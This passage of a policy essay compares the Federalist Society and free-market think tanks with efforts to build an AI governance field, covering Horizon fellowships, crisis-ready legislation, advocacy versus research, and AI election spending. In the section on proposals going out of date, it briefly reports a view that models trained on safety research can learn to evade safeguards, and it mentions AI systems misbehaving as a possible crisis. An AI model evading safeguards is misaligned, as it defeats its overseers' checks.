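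Another lesson is that conservatives did better by changing their ideas than by improving their marketing. Years of argument at Society events moved them from judicial restraint, the view that judges should mostly leave elected politicians alone, to a form of originalism based on the public meaning of the text. Debate probably improved the theory, but Southworth dates originalism's turn towards active judicial review to the 1990s. By then conservatives had a majority on the Supreme Court and groups eager to use it, so restraint appealed to them less than it had when their opponents controlled the courts.

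Some caution about Teles's account is also reasonable. One contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy thought he relied mainly on interviews with the organisations' leaders and on their internal files, and so lacked an outsider's view. Another noted that the book says almost nothing about religious conservatives, who built their own legal groups. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, a Harvard Law School review of the book, links the movement's rise to the decay of the New Deal order and the Reagan Revolution, neither of which a student debating society could have caused.

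### The copies

Teles thought the most serious mistake admirers could make was to build "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations. The Federalist Society suited a movement whose students were isolated and whose opponents controlled the law schools, and a movement with different problems would need a different kind of organisation.

Several groups of conservatives tried to copy the Federalist Society. The Benjamin Rush Society (2008) was for medical students, the Adam Smith Society for business students, and the Alexander Hamilton Society for students of foreign policy. All three borrowed eighteenth-century names, as the Federalist Society had, and planned to hold campus debates. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that liked the idea, described their early progress in about 2011. The Rush Society had chapters at 17 medical schools, but only ten had held an event, and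 its founder found that by their second year many students felt too overwhelmed to take part. Business students cared more about practical skills than ideas and left after two years. Meyer had once tried to start Federalist Society chapters in business schools and had given up. The Hamilton Society was the furthest along, working with students and faculty from at least 27 schools, although a conservative foreign policy is harder to define than a conservative reading of the Constitution.

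None of the copies has become as central to its field as the Federalist Society is to law. The same article points out that students started the original "in a dorm room", while donors and think tanks planned the newer groups from above. That may matter, but a simpler reason is that medicine and management have nothing like the federal bench, where presidents have hundreds of lifetime posts to fill and need someone to judge which candidates are sound. Foreign policy has political jobs, but they end with the administration.

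Liberals could also try to influence who became a judge, but their copy of the Federalist Society, the American Constitution Society, founded in 2001, has been less successful. It was still active in the autumn of 2026, when it held events on Supreme Court reform in several cities. A November panel, American Constitution Society's *The Supreme Court at a Crossroads* (2026), covered term limits and a binding ethics code for the justices. Such reforms mostly interest people who have lost control of appointments. One reason for the society's weaker results is that liberal law students had less need of a refuge, since their professors could already introduce them to one another and to judges. Luck also played a part, because Trump had three Supreme Court seats to fill in his first term and Joe Biden had one.

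Activists outside the legal field have also wanted a blueprint. Rick Perlstein, who wrote a history of Barry Goldwater's conservative movement, described getting calls from left-wing activists who wanted to build a progressive version of it. In a 2009 seminar on Teles's book, to which Farrell also contributed, Perlstein argued that interests move politics much more than ideas do, and that, if anything, progressives had too many ideas.

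### A debating club that helps choose judges

When Scalia died in February 2016, Trump was running for president and many conservatives didn't trust him to replace Scalia with someone similar. He published a list of possible nominees that the Federalist Society and the Heritage Foundation had heavily shaped, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's judicial machine as he takes tighter control of nominations* (2026). Leonard Leo, then the Society's executive vice president, later guided the selection of Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Trump's promise of conservative judges also helped him win over sceptical Republican elites, according to Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025).

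The Federalist Society hosts debates and also influences the selection of judges. Members still tend to describe it as a place to argue. Shapiro, in *The state of the conservative legal movement is strong*, calls it a "debating and networking society housed under a big tent". Wesley Hodges, formerly of American Compass, praised a national convention on whether private power can be as dangerous as public power, a question on which the Society's own coalition disagrees. But one of the Society's executives also helps to pick Supreme Court justices, and Philanthropy Roundtable credits one of its publications with persuading George W. Bush's administration to stop asking the American Bar Association to vet nominees.

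Both descriptions seem accurate, and Teles's account of by-products explains how both can be. Years of debates produce a large group of lawyers who know each other's views, and a president's advisers can then draw up a list of judicial candidates without the Society voting on anything. The danger is that this is now widely known, so it must be harder in 2026 than it was in 1985 to tell whether a student is joining for the intellectual interest or for a clerkship.

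### Trump's break with the Society

In late May 2025 a trade court blocked most of Trump's tariffs. Trump had appointed one of the three judges. He wrote online that he had relied on the Society's recommendations when he was new to Washington, and called Leo a "sleazebag" who "probably hates America". Leo replied, in The Hill's *This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*, that he was grateful to Trump for transforming the courts. The grievances predated the ruling. Robin points out in *Is the Conservative Crackup Finally Here?* that a legal group Leo partly funds had sued over the tariffs on China. Mike Davis, whose Article III Project now advises on nominees, complained in an interview quoted by Townhall that Society leaders "abandoned President Trump" when prosecutors were pursuing him.

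Trump's choice of judges changed much less than his language. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) found that his first five nominees of the second term all reported being members. The Gavel (2026), a legal newsletter, found that all but one of his confirmed appeals court nominees had appeared at a Society event. The exception was Emil Bove, one of his former personal lawyers, and even Bove had spoken to the Society's president after his nomination. An appearance is weak evidence of a close tie, because a conservative lawyer eminent enough for an appeals court has probably been invited at some point. But a source close to the process told the Washington Examiner that about 80 percent of the new nominees would have fitted in with those of the first term.

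Leo lost his access to Trump. The White House counsel's office now runs the selection of judges, Trump takes a personal interest, and lawyers who have worked for him get some preference. The Society's influence over Trump seems to have come from the shortage of other qualified conservatives, and very little from gratitude or Leo's advice. That influence therefore survived the quarrel, but it doesn't enable the Society to make a president listen.

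Trump also has limited control over the judges once they have lifetime posts. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against his tariffs, with Gorsuch and Barrett in the majority. Michigan Public's *Trump calls SCOTUS tariffs decision 'deeply disappointing' and lays out path forward* (2026) reports that he called the justices who had opposed him "fools" and "lapdogs". The ruling is some evidence that these judges take their legal views seriously, although many of the movement's older donors also wanted free trade. But Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* describes a term in which the conservative majority mostly sided with Trump on executive power.

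*Trump has now secured 300 lifetime judicial confirmations* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Senate had confirmed 300 of Trump's nominees to lifetime judgeships by December 2, 2026, 66 of them in his second term. The Democrats take over the Senate in January, which will probably slow confirmations more than his quarrel with Leo has. Davis and his allies can influence the lists of candidates now, but they can't quickly produce another set of candidates. The newest judge in McNeil's count is unusually young at 35 and left law school ten years ago, so a rival society that had begun recruiting students in 2025 would have few people ready for the bench before the mid-2030s.

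## Where the model fits AI policy and where it does not

### Training people for Washington

A law student who joined the Federalist Society in 1982 was many years away from a judgeship, but someone who applied for a Horizon Fellowship in August 2026 could be working for a Senate committee by the following summer. The fellowship, run by the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, pays people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies to work on policy in Washington. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

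Binghamton University reposted Horizon's latest call for applicants as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. They need to know their technology but don't need policy experience. The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. From January to March, new fellows learn part-time and online how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then decide which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, for six months, while the others get a year. All fellows can renew once. The host organisation directs the work and Horizon pays for it. A 1970 law allows this arrangement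 for Congress and federal agencies.

Horizon had made more than 80 full-time placements by early 2026, according to its job advert for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, and by that summer it counted over 100 fellows and alumni. Including its other programmes, it has helped more than 150 people into technology policy, according to its 2025 review, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon also reports that over 90 percent of alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government. That is encouraging, but people who apply for a policy fellowship already want a policy career, and some would have found one anyway. The Olin Foundation's staff gave too much weight to a similar number at Yale.

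Like the Federalist Society, the programme helps people meet future colleagues and employers and takes no official positions on policy. But there is no evidence that Horizon's founders copied the Society. When Politico asked about the fellowships, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also pay for technical fellows in Congress.

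The Federalist Society and Horizon also do different jobs. Teles thought the Society produced its network as a by-product of good debates, whereas Horizon sets out to place people. A president's advisers can infer something about a lawyer's beliefs from membership of the Society. Horizon says it doesn't select for opinions, so what an employer learns from a fellowship is that someone understands AI. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is a good record for a programme that trains advisers, but a funder would learn little from it about which officials would hold firm on AI risk under pressure.

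### Proposals that go out of date

Watney's plan for Coefficient Giving is the clearest current example of preparing ideas before politicians want them. He wants legislative language and implementation details ready in advance, along with good relationships with members of Congress, their staff, agencies and AI companies. His precedents are the Patriot Act, which followed the September 11 attacks, and the creation of NASA within a year of Sputnik. He thinks a large cyberattack, a child-safety crisis or strong evidence that a company's own systems were misbehaving could open a similar policy window for AI. If nobody has prepared, he expects panic, rules written by industry, or "whatever random provisions happen to be lying around". The wording is close to Friedman's, but Watney does not invoke either society.

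Many of the proposals he would keep ready are for institutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI systems, would need about $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the Trump administration's AI plan. He also suggests a body to investigate AI accidents, like the one that investigates plane crashes, and a reserve of technical experts who can get security clearances quickly.

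This emphasis makes sense because AI proposals go out of date much faster than free-market ones did. Friedman could recommend tighter control of the money supply for decades without rewriting the idea. Watney recalls that two or three years ago, people in AI safety agreed that models should learn from safety research during training, so that they would understand what humans want from them. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same research can teach a model to evade safeguards. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would have been defending an unworkable policy by 2025. A testing office can revise its own thresholds, but someone has to keep rewriting a binder of draft rules, which adds to the shortage of people.

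Watney also wants coalitions that include both parties. He argues that if an idea becomes identified with one faction, the other will define itself against it, and the next administration will dismantle whatever the last one built. Neither precedent offers much guidance here, because the free-market economists got their chance through Thatcher and Reagan, and the Federalist Society got its judges from Republican presidents. Judges keep their posts when the other party wins, but an AI testing office has no such protection, so it needs supporters in both parties more than the conservative lawyers did.

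### Thirty-two years

The Mont Pelerin Society first met in 1947, 32 years before Thatcher won her first election as party leader in 1979. The Federalist Society took about as long, with 34 years between its first conference and Trump's list of Supreme Court candidates. Thirty-two years from 2026 is 2058. Even counting from 2015, when Open Philanthropy began to fund AI governance, the same interval ends in 2047.

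Many AI forecasts have much shorter timelines. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress, but his median date for full automation was still 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month.

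Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which would give a movement that starts now 14 years. Fourteen years after its first meeting, the Mont Pelerin Society was just getting over the quarrel that had nearly destroyed it, and Britain and America still had Keynesian governments. Patel's forecast would give a new movement four years, and four years after the society's first meeting, Fisher had not yet founded the Institute of Economic Affairs. Either forecast could be wrong, and Erdil himself sees about an even chance that full automation comes later. A slow strategy could still work in that case, but people who take these dates seriously can't rely on it alone. Watney doubts there will be time for "a decade of iterative trial-and-error". He wants to compress that learning into a few years, partly by giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting them try different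 approaches.

Some parts of the older model can be done quickly. Manne's courses for federal judges lasted only weeks and apparently changed how they ruled, so short courses for officials look like one of the better options when there is little time. Recruiting people in mid-career also saves time, because they already have the reputations that a student would spend years acquiring. Horizon added a senior fellowship this year for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience, and its separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in the executive branch as soon as possible.

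Legislation is harder to speed up. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated in May 2025 that a bill with massive bipartisan support might lead to working regulations by October 2027. AI bills had no such support, and he thought building it could take another three years, pushing the date to about 2030.

Trust among strangers is probably the hardest part to speed up. In *The Flood*, a summer 2026 essay, Leicht writes that Washington is suspicious of new groups with a lot of money, and that such groups need experienced staff, some track record and time to test their messages. A scholarly school takes even longer to build, because its students have to become professors before they can teach the next generation. Nobody can control when the crisis comes either, although AI is changing so fast that it may produce one sooner than monetary policy did.

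### Research or advocacy

Hayek told Fisher to leave politics alone and reach the intellectuals first. In 2025, Green-Lowe gave nearly the opposite advice. He estimated that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. AI companies gain most of the profit from releasing a product early and bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. Green-Lowe thought researchers already understood this problem well enough, and that the field lacked the political effort to fix it.

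He answered several arguments for waiting. One was that nobody yet knows which policies are good. He replied that some modest ones, such as independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, would be worth adopting even if they only slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Another was that the field lacks skilled advocates. He thought people learn politics by doing it, and that writing papers is poor practice for persuading a senator. He also thought waiting would not avoid opposition, because four large technology companies together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 and would notice a serious bill whenever it appeared.

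One commenter objected that the contrast between 299 corporate lobbyists and a few safety groups was misleading, because some lobbyists at one firm had represented both OpenAI and a safety group in the same year. Green-Lowe agreed that a headcount is a poor measure of influence, but said he had only meant to show how many people were watching.

Another commenter thought that advocacy had already backfired. Safety advocates had taken their technical proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them by executive order, and this turned Republicans against ideas that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was shallow and blamed the use of an executive order, which has no sponsors from the other party. The commenter replied that executive action is tempting if Congress seems unlikely to act and time is short. This is a difficulty for anyone with short timelines,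 because the quickest route is often an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

The two sides were closer than they first seemed. When the commenter suggested preparing legislation for a crisis, Green-Lowe said that this had been his group's main strategy. The group had asked Congress to pass its bill immediately, but he had not been especially optimistic that it would. Although Green-Lowe was a prominent proponent of advocacy, in practice he was mostly doing what Friedman recommended.

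Encode, a group that Sneha Revanur founded at 15, is better evidence that political work can succeed quickly. It helped pass two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped* (2026) is an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. In it, Revanur describes how an earlier defeat made the California law possible. The governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, but then convened an expert commission whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53. Encode had built a relationship with the bill's sponsor during the first attempt, and it helped extend SB 53's rules to AI systems that companies use internally and haven't released.

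This is the founder's own account, and she doesn't claim that the laws directly changed much, since many companies were already writing the safety plans that the laws require. She thinks the main gain is that two large states now have some capacity to regulate AI if Congress does nothing. The case shows that a small group could get results within a few years without first converting a generation of intellectuals, but not that advocacy can replace research, because experts also did a good deal of the work.

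One reason may be that the public was already worried. A Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Hayek expected politicians to follow public opinion, but there is still no major federal AI law despite widespread public concern, which suggests that opinion turns into law less automatically than he thought.

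Some people in AI safety concluded that they should organise this worried public into a mass movement. Leicht opposed this in 2025, arguing that a mass movement needs simple, stable demands, which AI safety lacks. He added that AI safety has no visible measure of success, such as the number of road deaths, that would let campaigners change tactics without seeming to betray the cause. He expected broader anger about jobs or technology companies to take over the movement.

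He also worried that organisers would discredit support that already existed. Ninety-nine senators voted in 2025 to strip out a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thought they did so partly because the opposition looked grassroots. If a safety funder had visibly built that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. Expert groups would suffer too, because the public would associate them with the movement's worst moments.

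This is a good argument against a movement that depends on a few safety donors, but a weaker one against popular politics in general. Leicht himself recommends narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or workers, and he praises Encode, Revanur's group. Encode began as a network of student volunteers but changed course because it found their energy hard to turn into results. It now works with conservative family groups, actors who fear voice cloning, and mothers whose children died after using AI companions.

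Such alliances can make compromise harder, as Leicht described a year later in *The Flood*. In 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI. In exchange, the industry would get preemption, meaning that federal law would override many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one ran advertisements against its Democratic sponsor. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought the safety groups' allies would never have accepted preemption in return for narrow safety rules. The groups may have been right to hold out for a better deal, but the coalition made it hard for them to consider this one.

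### Who gains and who pays

Unlike free-market economists, advocates of AI governance mostly ask rich companies to accept costs, and the main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is spread across everyone. In this respect AI governance is closer to environmentalism, although some of Encode's allies have a direct stake in particular rules.

The industry can also pay for its own side. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), campaigns for lighter regulation with money from technology executives and investors. It had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On the other side, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave $20 million to a nonprofit called Public First Action, so one large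 AI company is already part of the constituency for regulation.

Safety groups have been less outmatched than this suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, against the industry side's $22 million, and that neither side had achieved much. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two main networks put $21.3 million into a single Democratic primary in New York. The candidate they fought over, Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, and he lost. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November. Republicans did badly everywhere that year, so these losses are little help in judging whether voters were punishing AI money.

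Much more money may be coming, because many employees of AI companies care about safety and stand to become very rich as their firms go public. Leicht thinks Washington has too few groups ready to use their donations well, and that putting the money through a handful of similar organisations would give opponents an easy target. He would prefer to have many groups with different politics, which is fairly close to the practice of spreading bets that Teles admired.

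Donors who hold AI shares would be an unusual constituency, because their wealth comes from the industry they want to restrain. The early conservative law firms sometimes dropped cases that would have hurt a backer, and a safety group with such donors could face similar pressure. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes the charge more generally. But not every such donor would protect the industry. Leicht has found that their views range widely, and some want the most advanced systems kept inside the labs.

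Critics made a version of this complaint about Horizon in 2023. Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of three senators leading work on AI legislation, and a fellow in a fourth office who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which funded Horizon, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Muehlhauser, who wrote the field-building study, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could be writing laws on matters where their funder had a stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the arrangement would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and lead to a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford.

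Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or send fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said his organisation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows and was not motivated by money. He added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that rules on the most powerful systems would burden big companies more than small ones.

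These replies answer the charge of profiteering better than the charge of influence. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. A funder can shape a debate honestly, just by funding people interested in one set of problems. Zwetsloot's best defence was that Congress badly lacks technical staff and, without the fellows, would depend more on corporate lobbyists. He hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

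Two years later the Washington Examiner raised a different worry, that fellows were promoting limits on selling advanced chips to China, which effective altruists support. One fellow had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it, and many national security hawks wanted similar rules independently of Horizon. The institute repeated that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the work. It also said it had many donors. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings from 2022 to 2024 show $30.1 million from 11 funders, but the largest share, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, another foundation run by Open Philanthropy's main donors.

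By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the funders directly. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Two months earlier, Horizon's call for applicants had listed the Pentagon among the places where its former fellows worked.
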